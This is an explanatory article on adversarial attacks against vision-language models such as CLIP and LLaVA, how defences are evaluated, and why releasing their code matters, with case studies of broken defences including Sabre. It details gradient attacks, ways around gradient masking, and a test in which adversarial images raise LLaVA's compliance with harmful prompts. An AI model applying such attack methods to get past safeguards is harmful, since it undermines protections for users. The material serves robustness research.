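# Code release and the reproducibility of adversarial defence results for vision-language models

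## Vision-language models, adversarial attacks and what a robustness claim says

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that processes images and text together, either to match them or to give text answers about an image. Such models can fail on a deliberately altered image, even when the alteration is too small for a person to see. Researchers have proposed many defences against these attacks, and *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026), an overview of the field, lists sixteen. A paper that proposes a defence usually reports how often the defended model stays correct under attack. Outside researchers need the defence's code and trained weights to check that figure, as well as a clear idea of what it measures.

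### How CLIP classifies an image, and what chat models take over from it

Most of this research concerns CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into the same vector space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, called an embedding. Training made the embeddings of true pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar, as measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

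To classify a photograph, the user writes one short text per category, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP embeds the photograph and all the texts and picks the text with the highest cosine similarity. With φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder and t₁ to t_K for the K texts:

predicted class of x = the k that maximises cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no further training on the categories. The wording of the texts affects the result. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3% in accuracy by putting the category name into the template "A photo of a {label}." and another 3.5% by averaging over 80 templates. The templates are therefore part of the classifier, and anyone who reruns a test with different templates is testing a slightly different classifier.

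Chat models that read images often reuse CLIP's image encoder. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which joins that encoder to Vicuna, an open language model. A trained matrix converts the image features into vectors the same size as Vicuna's word embeddings, and Vicuna processes them together with the question. Training left the encoder's weights unchanged, so an image that misleads CLIP's encoder also gives LLaVA misleading features.

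Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, measured how well an attack on one chat model transfers to another with the same CLIP encoder. They altered photographs to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions, then gave the same photographs to LLaVA, which shares the encoder but has a different language model. LLaVA's score on CIDEr, which rates agreement with captions written by people, fell from 115.5 on unaltered photographs to 25.5 on the altered ones. They also swapped in a more robust encoder without retraining anything else. This raised LLaVA's average score over four captioning and question-answering tasks under direct attack from 1.0 to 26.3, but lowered its average on unaltered images from 76.2 to 65.0. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, also found that a more robust CLIP encoder makes LLaVA more robust. All of this evidence comes from chat models built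 on CLIP, so chat models with other encoders would need separate tests.

### Adversarial examples and the attack that finds them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any colour value of a pixel. These values are usually stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each one by at most four. Papers mark this kind of limit with ℓ∞.

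The attacker in most of these tests has white-box access, meaning the model's weights and the ability to compute gradients from them. A gradient shows how the model's loss, a number that grows as the answer moves away from the correct one, would respond to a small change in each pixel. The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a study of image classifiers and not of VLMs, give its update as

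xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss and α the step size. The attacker computes the gradient, keeps only its sign for each pixel value, and moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The attacker repeats this for a fixed number of steps, such as ten in "PGD-10". For CLIP the loss usually comes from the cosine similarities, so each step moves the image's embedding away from that of the correct text.

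Ten attack steps are enough to defeat an undefended CLIP model. In Fu and Zhang's comparison, PGD-10 with a budget of only 1/255 cuts CLIP's accuracy on Oxford Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs, from 87.4% to 1.0%.

Mądry and colleagues also gave a reason to use PGD as a standard test of robustness. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist, and they used only MNIST and CIFAR10, which contain very small images. The conjecture also assumes useful gradients, which some defences do not provide.

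### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is stricter. A test image counts as correct only if the model gets it right under every change within the budget, and one successful change anywhere in the budget turns it into a failure. For n test images xᵢ with labels yᵢ and a model f:

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

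The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the minimum is the worst case for each image, and the sum averages over images. Mądry and colleagues expressed the same idea as the expected value of the largest loss the attacker can cause. Counting right answers instead of measuring loss gives the formula above.

Nobody computes that minimum by trying every case, because an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels holds 150,528 values, and at 4/255 each can take up to nine whole-number settings. An attack tries only a few of these combinations. If it succeeds, it proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a better attack may succeed where it fails. The robust accuracy reported in a paper is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

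The definition also gives readers a simple way to check reported results. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy on the same images, because the attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged.

### Three families of defence

Adversarial fine-tuning continues the training of CLIP's image encoder on adversarial examples. The method that later work most often builds on is TeCoA, from Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. TeCoA generates adversarial images during training and adjusts the encoder so that each one lands close to the text embedding of its correct category and away from the others. FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses no labels or texts. It minimises

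max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²

which keeps the embedding of the worst altered image z near the embedding that the original CLIP gave to the clean image x. Because FARE ties the encoder to its old output and TeCoA ties it to ImageNet's category names, FARE loses less elsewhere. On thirteen other datasets the original CLIP averages 73.1% clean accuracy, FARE 61.1% and TeCoA 54.2%, with both defences trained at 4/255. The two remain reference points for new work, including *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

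Test-time defences leave the trained weights as released and change the input, its features or the prompt when someone uses the model. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. Their method adds noise and measures the movement. If the embedding moves unusually little, the method runs a few PGD steps (two by default) to push it away from its attacked position. The attack they define assumes full knowledge of CLIP's weights and gradients, but not knowledge of the counterattack. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence are called adaptive attacks. Fu and Zhang divide test-time defences into those that tune prompts for each image and those that only change the image or its embedding.

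Safeguards against harmful answers address another failure, in which a chat model complies with a dangerous request, sometimes because of a crafted image. They filter the request, the image or the answer, or they train the model to refuse. To score these safeguards, researchers must decide which answers are harmful, and they often use another language model, the judge model, to do this. The families of defence can overlap. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on 40 harmful prompts, together with an adversarial image made with a budget of 16/255. The model complied with 24 prompts when it used the original CLIP encoder and 15 when it used the FARE encoder. Without an attack, the counts were 12 and 13, so FARE removed most of the increase caused by the attack but did not reduce the compliance that existed without it. Schlarmann and colleagues called this test preliminary and warned that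 it might overestimate robustness.

### The parts of a robustness claim

Schlarmann and colleagues report that FARE reaches 32.4% robust accuracy on zero-shot classification. The full claim has six parts.

| Part | In this claim |
|---|---|
| Model | CLIP with the ViT-L/14 image encoder, after FARE fine-tuning at 4/255 ("FARE4") |
| Data | Average over thirteen classification datasets, none of them used in the fine-tuning |
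| Budget | 4/255 |
| Attack | Two versions of APGD, a refinement of PGD, with 100 iterations each |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box access to the fine-tuned model |
| Number | 32.4% of images still correct |

Without the model itself, the name FARE is not enough to identify what was tested. On Oxford Pets, FARE4 keeps 50.7% accuracy at an attack budget of 4/255. Fu and Zhang list FARE at only 31.1% on the same dataset, although their smaller budget of 1/255 should make the defender's job easier. Their score is lower because they used ViT-B/32, a smaller version of CLIP. Even two models with the same method and architecture can differ. In an appendix to *Robust CLIP*, a freshly trained ViT-B/32 TeCoA clearly outperforms the checkpoint (the saved weights) that Mao and colleagues had trained.

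The choice of datasets matters at least as much. Averaged over thirteen datasets, FARE4's robust accuracy is 32.4% and TeCoA's is 31.9%, but on ImageNet TeCoA leads by 44.3% to 33.3%. FARE4's results among the thirteen range from 2.6% on aircraft types to 74.4% on STL-10, a set of everyday objects. The average includes PCAM, a two-category test of tumour detection in tissue images, where FARE4 scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack. A model can score about 50% on such a test by giving every image the same answer, and no attack would lower that score. By definition, robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same images under the same settings, so something differed between the two measurements. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE4 and 30.9% for TeCoA, which reduces FARE4's lead from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points.

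Without the budget, the same model on the same data could be credited with 61.1% (no attack), 45.9% (2/255) or 32.4% (4/255).

If a robustness claim omits the attack, readers can't tell how hard anyone tried to break the model. Schlarmann and colleagues made LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder output their chosen sentence in every trial when they ran 10,000 attack iterations, but far less often with 500. A tester who stopped at 500 would have credited an undefended model with some robustness. Results for the same named model can also differ between papers. Wang and colleagues report 35.4% robust accuracy for FARE4 on ImageNet at 4/255, about two points above the figure in the original FARE paper. Their clean accuracy for it also differs slightly (70.8% against 70.4%), so the attack is probably not the only thing that changed.

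An attack's success can depend entirely on what the attacker knows about the model. LLaVA with the FARE4 encoder has a caption score of 102.4 on unaltered photographs. A white-box attack on that model at 4/255 lowers the score to 40.9. If the attacker instead has to prepare the images on LLaVA with the original encoder and transfer them, the score is 105.3, so the attack does no damage.

Without a figure and a unit, "robust" could describe two different results for the same model. Schlarmann and colleagues call the FARE4 version of LLaVA completely robust against targeted attacks because none of 150 attempts to force a chosen sentence succeeded at a perturbation budget of 4/255. At the same budget, an attack that only had to spoil the caption reduced the model's caption score to 40.9.

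### Reproduction and replication

A reproduction tests whether an independent team can obtain the reported result with the paper's own artifact, meaning its code, weights, data and instructions. A replication tests the claim with an independent team's own implementation or experiment. Reproducing the FARE claim would mean running the released weights through the released evaluation and checking whether the result is 32.4%. Fine-tuning CLIP afresh from the paper's description, or writing a new attack on the released weights, would be replication.

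A robustness result can be reproducible but wrong. If the evaluation code uses a weak attack, rerunning it will give the same inflated robustness figure. If a replication finds less robustness than the paper reported, the defence may be weaker than claimed, or the new team may have missed a training detail that the paper left out.

The literature uses "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. Some writers swap their meanings and others treat them as synonyms, so readers can conclude very little from a sentence such as "we replicated the baseline" until they know whose code and weights the team ran.

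## Why checking a robustness claim needs the defence's code

Outside researchers need a working copy of a defence to check whether the authors' attack on it was too weak. They have to attack the defence themselves, because rerunning the authors' own evaluation can't show this.

### Why mistakes make a defence look stronger

A reported robust accuracy is an upper bound, as explained earlier, because no attack tries every change within the budget. If a(xᵢ) is the altered image that attack a produces from test image xᵢ, then

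(1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ] ≥ robust accuracy

The robust accuracy that a paper reports is an upper bound on the defence's accuracy under the strongest attack within the budget. This is true of any attack that keeps to the budget, however weak. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, warn that such an upper bound may give a false sense of security.

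Several attacks together give a tighter bound, provided the tester combines them image by image. Suppose one attack fools the model on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but trying both reduces accuracy to zero. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore recommend in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an image count as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

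Ordinary accuracy is much easier to measure than robustness, because it is an average, and a few hundred or a few thousand random test images are enough to estimate it fairly. Robustness depends on the worst case, which random testing reveals little about. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

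Mistakes in the two kinds of measurement also tend to push the result in opposite directions. A bug in ordinary machine-learning code usually lowers accuracy, and the researcher looks for the cause of the disappointing number. There are exceptions, such as accidentally training on the test data, which Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, list among the errors that can invalidate an experiment. A bug in an attack usually makes the attack fail more often, so the defence scores higher and the researchers, who hoped for that result, have little reason to look for a mistake.

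One such mistake came from a default setting in AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks. AutoAttack returns the original image if its attack fails or if the model already gets the image wrong. Some researchers ran it on a robust classifier and then fed its output to the same classifier with their defence added, so most of the images they fed in were unaltered. Croce and colleagues measured the effect on SODEF, a defence that adds a specially designed layer to a robust classifier. With AutoAttack's output, SODEF scored 60.9% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. When they instead used the most damaging images the attack had found, whether or not those had fooled the first classifier, SODEF scored 52.2%, lower than the 53.9% the classifier scored without it.

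An attack can also fail because the defence gives it useless gradients, even though adversarial examples exist. This is called gradient masking, and it stops PGD from making progress. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a workaround called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence normally to get its output, but computes the gradient with a smooth, similar function in place of the step that causes the problem. If that step is a filter that barely changes the image, the attacker can ignore it when computing the gradient. For defences that make random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. To use either technique well, the attacker has to know what each step of the defence does, and the code is the most reliable source for that.

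### The 2019 recommendations on code

Carlini and colleagues asked researchers who publish defences to release the full source code, the trained model, and a script that runs the whole defence on an input with a single command. They also asked for an installation guide that lists every dependency.

Their main reason was that even careful evaluations can contain subtle but fundamental flaws, and other people are much more likely to analyse a defence if they have its code. They also thought it difficult to specify a defence completely in a conference paper of about eight pages, so they treated the code as the definitive description of the algorithm. Reimplementing a defence is also slow. When Athalye and colleagues tested a set of defences in 2018, they spent five times longer reimplementing them than attacking them.

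Trained weights matter most to researchers who can't afford to retrain the model. Carlini and colleagues asked authors to release the same model they had evaluated, as far as the underlying software allows, because results from a different model might not be comparable with the paper's. An outsider who is just starting also needs a simple, correct script for running the defence on one image, because developers usually write evaluation code to get through a whole test set quickly.

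### The record from image classifiers

The case for releasing code came from several rounds of broken defences. These defences all protected image classifiers, mostly on small images, so their failures don't show how often defences for VLMs fail.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images. Seven had no public code, and Carlini and Wagner could not get it from the authors, so they rebuilt those seven. Six of the ten methods did significantly worse than their authors had believed, even against an attacker who doesn't take the defence into account. Attacks tailored to each detector got past all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and the other two helped only on simple datasets.

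One of those detectors shows how a poor attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. The detector runs the classifier many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and flags an image if the predictions vary too much. The first attack tailored to it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their own loss function, which gave the optimiser values on very different scales. With a better loss, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The defence still forced larger changes to the images than any other they tested, and they considered it the only one not completely broken.

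Another detector shows what can go wrong when outsiders have to train a model themselves. It looked for signs of attack in the classifier's inner layers, and the rebuilt version also caught 99% of simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner found it very difficult to train against a stronger attack. Their best version caught 81% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones. The detector's designers could reasonably ask whether they would have trained a better one.

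In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR. Seven relied on gradient masking. Six of those, tested without the adversarial training that some of them add, fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack, and the seventh kept 55%. The other two held up, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% on CIFAR-10. Complete source code was available for only four of the nine defences, including three that relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues published their own implementations of all nine.

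Even so, the version they attacked wasn't always identical to the original. PixelDefend, which cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it, had a claimed accuracy of 46% under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9%, but they used a newer generative model than the original defence did, because a trained copy was available.

Athalye and colleagues could first confirm the published result for another defence, thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. The defence combined this encoding with adversarial training. They obtained the published 80% accuracy using the original attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own. Adversarial training without the encoding achieved higher accuracy than that.

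In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences that had already been tested with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Someone has to study each defence and tune an attack to it, which is much easier with the code. Researchers often depend on the goodwill of a defence's developers to get that code. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), a later attack on detection methods, thanks the defences' developers for agreeing to share theirs.

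Croce and colleagues examined nine defences that, like the counterattack for CLIP described earlier, run an optimisation each time someone uses the model. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, at a perturbation budget of 8/255 except where noted.

| Defence | Published | Re-evaluated | Same model without the defence | Code and weights used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | Official code, public weights |
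| Closed-loop control (2/255) | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | Official code, newly trained model |
| HD | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | New implementation, public weights |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | Official code, public weights |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | Official code and weights |
| ATLD+ | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | Official code and weights |
| AID-purifier | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | Official code and weights |
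| Contrastive purification | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | Official code and weights |
| ADP | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | Public weights from other projects |

Five of the nine defences used a classifier that was already robust, and none of the five improved on it. Closed-loop control had no trained weights available and some of its settings were undocumented, so Croce and colleagues searched for settings that came close to the paper's results. Using the original attack, they measured 34.5% robust accuracy, compared with about 50% in the paper, and an adaptive attack reduced this to 5.6%. HD had no official code, so they wrote their own version and checked it with default AutoAttack, which gave a figure in line with the published one for the same classifier.

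Skilled researchers rebuilt the defences in these studies without their code and still broke them. Working without the code took longer and left more room for dispute over whether they had rebuilt the defences correctly. The record also can't include defences that nobody had time to rebuild.

### Sabre

Such a dispute arose over Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras that filters noise from an input before it reaches a classifier. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, accepted their paper for 2024. Diallo and Patras reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, against 29% for the previous best defence. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini describes how he broke Sabre and three later versions of it. His blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*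 (2024), includes more of the correspondence.

Some of the published numbers were impossible. One graph put Sabre's accuracy above 60% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. As Carlini explains, an attacker with that much freedom can turn every digit into the same grey square. With ten possible digits, no classifier can then get more than about 10% right. The Sabre paper also reported higher accuracy on recordings of spoken commands under a seven-step PGD attack (95.40%) than without an attack (83.57%).

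Carlini found the cause in Sabre's evaluation code. The code applied BPDA to the filter, which already had a usable gradient. This replaced that gradient with a much worse one and severely weakened the attack. Carlini removed BPDA by editing one line and reran the original evaluation. Accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 fell below 5%, and then to 0% when he raised the number of attack steps from 7 to 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also fell to 0%.

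The authors accepted that this attack worked, then released a second version that rounds pixel values before filtering them. They told Carlini that the rounding had always been part of the defence and that they had left it out of the paper as unimportant. They had written their own differentiable rounding function, but its gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere, so PGD moved away from adversarial examples. Carlini added BPDA, again in one line, and his attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. On MNIST, where the new version turned every pixel black or white, it succeeded on 21%. Earlier researchers had reported 13% for black-and-white rounding with no other defence, so Sabre seemed to make the rounding less effective.

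Sabre's authors had not provided trained CIFAR-10 weights, so Carlini had trained a model with their code and attacked it. They replied that the fix needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini writes that he emailed them six times over six weeks for the details and then asked the conference's programme chairs to help, without success. He published his findings on 6 May 2024.

Later that month the authors released a third version, with about 300 lines of changes, along with a trained CIFAR-10 model. The new code rounded the inputs to eight levels without smoothing. This made the gradient zero everywhere, and the defence appeared to keep 90% accuracy under PGD. When Carlini disabled the rounding to generate the attack and restored it for the final test, accuracy fell to 0%. He did this on the day he received the trained model, after weeks with neither a trained model nor the code for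 the promised adjustment.

On 4 June the authors released a fourth version with no rounding. According to Carlini, they said it matched the experiments in the paper, although they had earlier called rounding a necessary part of the defence. He ran their unmodified evaluation on their CIFAR-10 model and got 100% accuracy under PGD. The paper reported 93%, so he concluded that this could not be the original code. Since PGD was raising the accuracy, he reversed its steps, and accuracy dropped to 4%. He sent the authors the adversarial images, but by his account they were unwilling to check them.

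Carlini printed in full the authors' reply to his criticisms of the evaluation. The reply doesn't address the later attacks. The authors explained the higher accuracy under attack as a side effect of noise removal, since clean recordings contain noise too. Carlini answers in the blog post that, if so, leaving the recordings unchanged would be a stronger attack than any they had used. On the budget of 0.5, they accepted that his limit was sound in theory but said that no particular attack was guaranteed to find the necessary changes. That is true of the attacks they ran, but it means that their figure measured those attacks and not Sabre's robustness.

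They had also understood "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best existing attack for each input, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. By that definition they had tested what they intended to, but readers who knew the usual meaning would have thought the claim much stronger. Carlini's account is the only evidence for the private correspondence, but his changes to the code are short enough for anyone with the released versions to check.

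### Whether publication helps attackers

A defence's code and weights are as useful to attackers as to reviewers. If a company relies on a defence in a product, publishing them could make the product easier to attack. Hicsonmez and colleagues list security, legal concerns and competition among the reasons companies give for withholding code.

The usual reply is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about how it works except a small secret, such as an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to defences, and accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet both conditions. A fixed vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it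 by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

Even an acceptable secret may not protect a defence much. One defence in the 2018 group transformed images at random before classifying them, and its creators thought it crucial that attackers didn't know the random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged over possible choices and reduced accuracy to 0% without knowing the actual ones. Hidden weights didn't help one of the 2017 detectors either. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of it on different halves of the data and attacked only the first, but 98% of the images they produced also fooled the second. They had to change the images only 4% more than in the same test on an unprotected model.

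The objection still has some force for weights. Athalye and colleagues think a convincing test should give the attacker the architecture, the training method and query access to the model, but they accept that the weights might stay secret. Secrecy can also stop a less determined attacker. In the FARE tests described earlier, attack images prepared on LLaVA with its original encoder did no damage to the version with the FARE encoder. But that attacker hadn't tried to build a copy of the defence, and the 2017 detector failed against an attacker who did.

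A company can keep its product's weights private and still publish a research model with the same defence. But it can't reasonably publish a claim of white-box robustness and withhold what others need to test it. Hicsonmez and colleagues also doubt that secrecy gains a company much once it has published a paper. If the paper contains enough detail for a reimplementation, competitors and attackers can rebuild the method, so secrecy delays them only a little. A paper without that detail has little scientific value.

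### Drummond's objection

Drummond, a critic of the reproducible research movement, argues that rerunning an experiment isn't what makes science sound. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) points out that he uses "replicability" for what most others call reproducibility, so in the terms used here, he objects to the emphasis on reproduction.

According to *Reproducible Pattern Recognition Research* (2016), he thinks that an exact rerun does little except expose outright fraud, and that science advances when researchers change something and test the claim again. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) reports that he also fears compulsory code release would lead reviewers to accept papers on technically weak grounds. He doesn't oppose open science as such.

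The record of broken defences supports much of this. Croce and colleagues ran the official code for contrastive purification and obtained 67.0% robust accuracy with AutoAttack, close enough to the published 67.8% that a rerun would have counted as a success. Their own attack reduced robust accuracy to 58.4%, slightly below that of the classifier without the defence. *Reproducible Research* (2020) likewise notes that reproducibility doesn't prevent poor analyses, though it gives people a basis for discussing possible problems and how to fix them. Drummond's worry about reviewers is also fair, since reviewers accepted the Sabre paper even though it contained impossible numbers.

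Drummond's argument is weaker as a case against releasing code, because code has uses besides rerunning an experiment. Carlini had Sabre's code, so he could remove BPDA from its evaluation with a one-line edit and test the claim again. Changing one thing and retesting is the kind of work Drummond values. Independent reimplementation is often possible (Raff reimplemented 63.5% of 255 machine-learning papers without consulting their code), but when an attack succeeds on a reimplemented defence, the original developers can reply that the copy was wrong. Sabre's authors said much the same about the CIFAR-10 model that Carlini had trained, and he could answer them only after they released new code and a model of their own.

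## How often code is released, and what conferences require

Slightly fewer than half of the papers at leading machine learning and computer vision conferences come with public code, and about a fifth come with trained weights. Such figures come from surveys of all kinds of papers or of defences for image classifiers, so they give only a rough idea of how often researchers release defences for VLMs. Most of these conferences encourage authors to publish code but don't require it.

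### Code and weights at five conferences

Hicsonmez and colleagues examined 55,377 papers from 2021 to 2025 from leading conferences in computer vision (CVPR and ICCV) and machine learning (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS).

A program collected the web addresses in each paper, and a language model with 8 billion parameters picked the one most likely to lead to the paper's own code. The program then tried to copy the repository, the online folder that holds the code, from that address. If the address led to a project page, the program looked there for a link to the repository. The language model then went through the repository's instructions and files and recorded whether they included training code, test code and weights. Its prompt prohibited guessing and required a quotation to support each answer.

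CVPR accepted 2,872 papers in 2025. The language model found a likely code link in 1,962 of them, and the program copied 1,559 repositories. Of these, 1,267 had training or test code (44% of accepted papers) and 746 had weights (26%). More than a third of the likely links therefore led to no training or test code. Many links were dead, and some repositories held only a short description of the project.

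The table shows the same percentages for all five conferences, calculated from the survey's counts. Each cell compares the previous edition with 2025. The previous edition was in 2024, except for ICCV, which takes place every two years.

| Conference | Training or test code | Training code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46.2% → 44.1% | 43.2% → 38.7% | 29.2% → 26.0% |
| ICCV | 47.9% → 41.0% | 46.0% → 35.0% | 30.0% → 25.4% |
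| ICLR | 52.2% → 51.3% | 48.6% → 45.2% | 21.6% → 21.9% |
| ICML | 43.7% → 44.5% | 40.2% → 39.4% | 15.6% → 15.9% |
| NeurIPS | 50.9% → 49.3% | 47.1% → 36.4% | 21.0% → 16.7% |

Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with training code fell at all five conferences in 2025, but the share with code of either kind changed little at ICLR and rose slightly at ICML. These counts only partly support their claim of a marked decline in code sharing at all five. The overall share of accepted papers with code of either kind rose from 39% in 2021 to 47% in 2025.

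A missing training script matters more for some defences than for others. An outsider can attack a fine-tuned CLIP model with only its weights and the code that runs it, but without the training code it is hard to find out which data the model was trained on, or whether the data included test images. A test-time defence usually has no new weights to release, so its test code may be all that anyone needs.

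### How far to trust the counts

The language model's labels are the weakest part of the survey. Hicsonmez and colleagues adjusted their prompts until the answers matched their own reading of 100 randomly chosen papers. They report no check on a separate set of papers, and they lacked the resources to calculate error bars. They think the remaining errors are small and slightly overstate how many papers have code or weights. For example, the model sometimes picked a link to a tool the paper only mentioned, and the prompt allowed it to count explicit training or testing instructions in place of code.

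Other features of the method may lower the figures. The program followed links, so it would have missed code that authors uploaded to a conference website as a separate file. The percentages also cover all accepted papers, including theoretical ones that may have no code to release.

The NeurIPS figures for 2025 warrant particular caution. The model found a likely code link in 96% of the papers, up from 86% the year before, but the program could not copy 41% of the linked repositories. One possible reason is that the model mistook web addresses in the checklist that NeurIPS authors attach to their papers for code links.

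The measured rate of code release also depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers search. In an earlier count based only on abstracts, about 20% of the 2024 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had public code. Hicsonmez and colleagues searched the full text and found public code for 49%.

The survey didn't involve running the code, so its counts don't show how much of the code works. It used the language model to search for open complaints about installation or reproducing results, and found them in 489 of the 10,478 repositories copied for 2025, or under 5%. But a repository that few people have tried to use will attract few complaints.

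The survey also can't provide a separate rate for VLM defences. Hicsonmez and colleagues sorted each paper into one of ten topics and reported that the share of papers with code fell in most topics. A defence for CLIP could belong under "Trustworthy, Fair and Robust Machine Learning" or "Multimodal Learning", and both topics include many papers unrelated to adversarial attacks.

### How often outsiders can run the code

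Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) went further and tried to run the code they found, because *AutoAdvExBench* needed working defences to test whether AI agents can break them. They began with 612,495 papers from a preprint server and used a simple classifier to pick out about 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning. A language model reduced these to 1,652 that might propose or discuss defences. The researchers discarded those without a link to code and checked the rest by hand, which left 211 papers that definitely described defences, had code and differed enough from one another to include.

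They then tried to run all 211. After a few hours of manual effort on each, they had working code for 46 papers, or 22%. Outdated software libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures. The working code for some papers included a version by someone other than the original authors.

These were all defences for images, mostly built for classifiers, and they were not a random sample. For example, Carlini and colleagues kept only one or a few versions of adversarial training because dozens of published variants differ little from an attacker's point of view. Dividing 211 by 1,652 does not give the share of defence papers with code, since the larger group deliberately included doubtful cases and the smaller one left out near-duplicates. Carlini and colleagues say they are not claiming that the other papers contain errors. In many cases they had simply failed to set up a compatible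 software environment, and someone with more time might have succeeded.

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, looked for code from a broader group of papers and tried to run it. They selected 744 papers from four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022, all of which trained and evaluated a machine-learning model, for any purpose. If a paper had no link to code, they searched for its title online and checked the authors' websites. They found code for 40% of the papers, and 44% of that code ran, so about 18% of the papers had code they could run.

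They spent at most an hour setting up and debugging each artifact that didn't run immediately. With more time, they would probably have got more of them to run. Code that runs may still give different results from those in the paper, so 18% is not the share of papers whose results they reproduced.

The two run rates, 22% and 44%, aren't directly comparable because the samples and time limits differed. Neither rate measures how many VLM defences have code that runs today. Those defences are newer, so their software has had less time to go out of date, but their releases can still lack instructions or weights.

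### Test-Time Padding, a VLM defence with promised code

Readers can also count a paper as having code when its authors have only promised to release it. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed Test-Time Padding, a defence for CLIP, in *TTP* and wrote in the abstract that they would release the code soon. The abstract on the CVPR 2026 website still had the same sentence in May 2026. A web search in October 2026 found no repository, though one may exist.

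The defence adds a border to each image and compares CLIP's embeddings with and without it. If the cosine similarity is above 0.8, it treats the image as clean and classifies it normally. Otherwise it makes several randomly altered copies, keeps the ones CLIP classifies most confidently, and adjusts the border by one optimisation step to make the predictions more confident. It then combines the predictions, giving more weight to copies whose embeddings are close to that of the image with the border and far from that of the attacked image.

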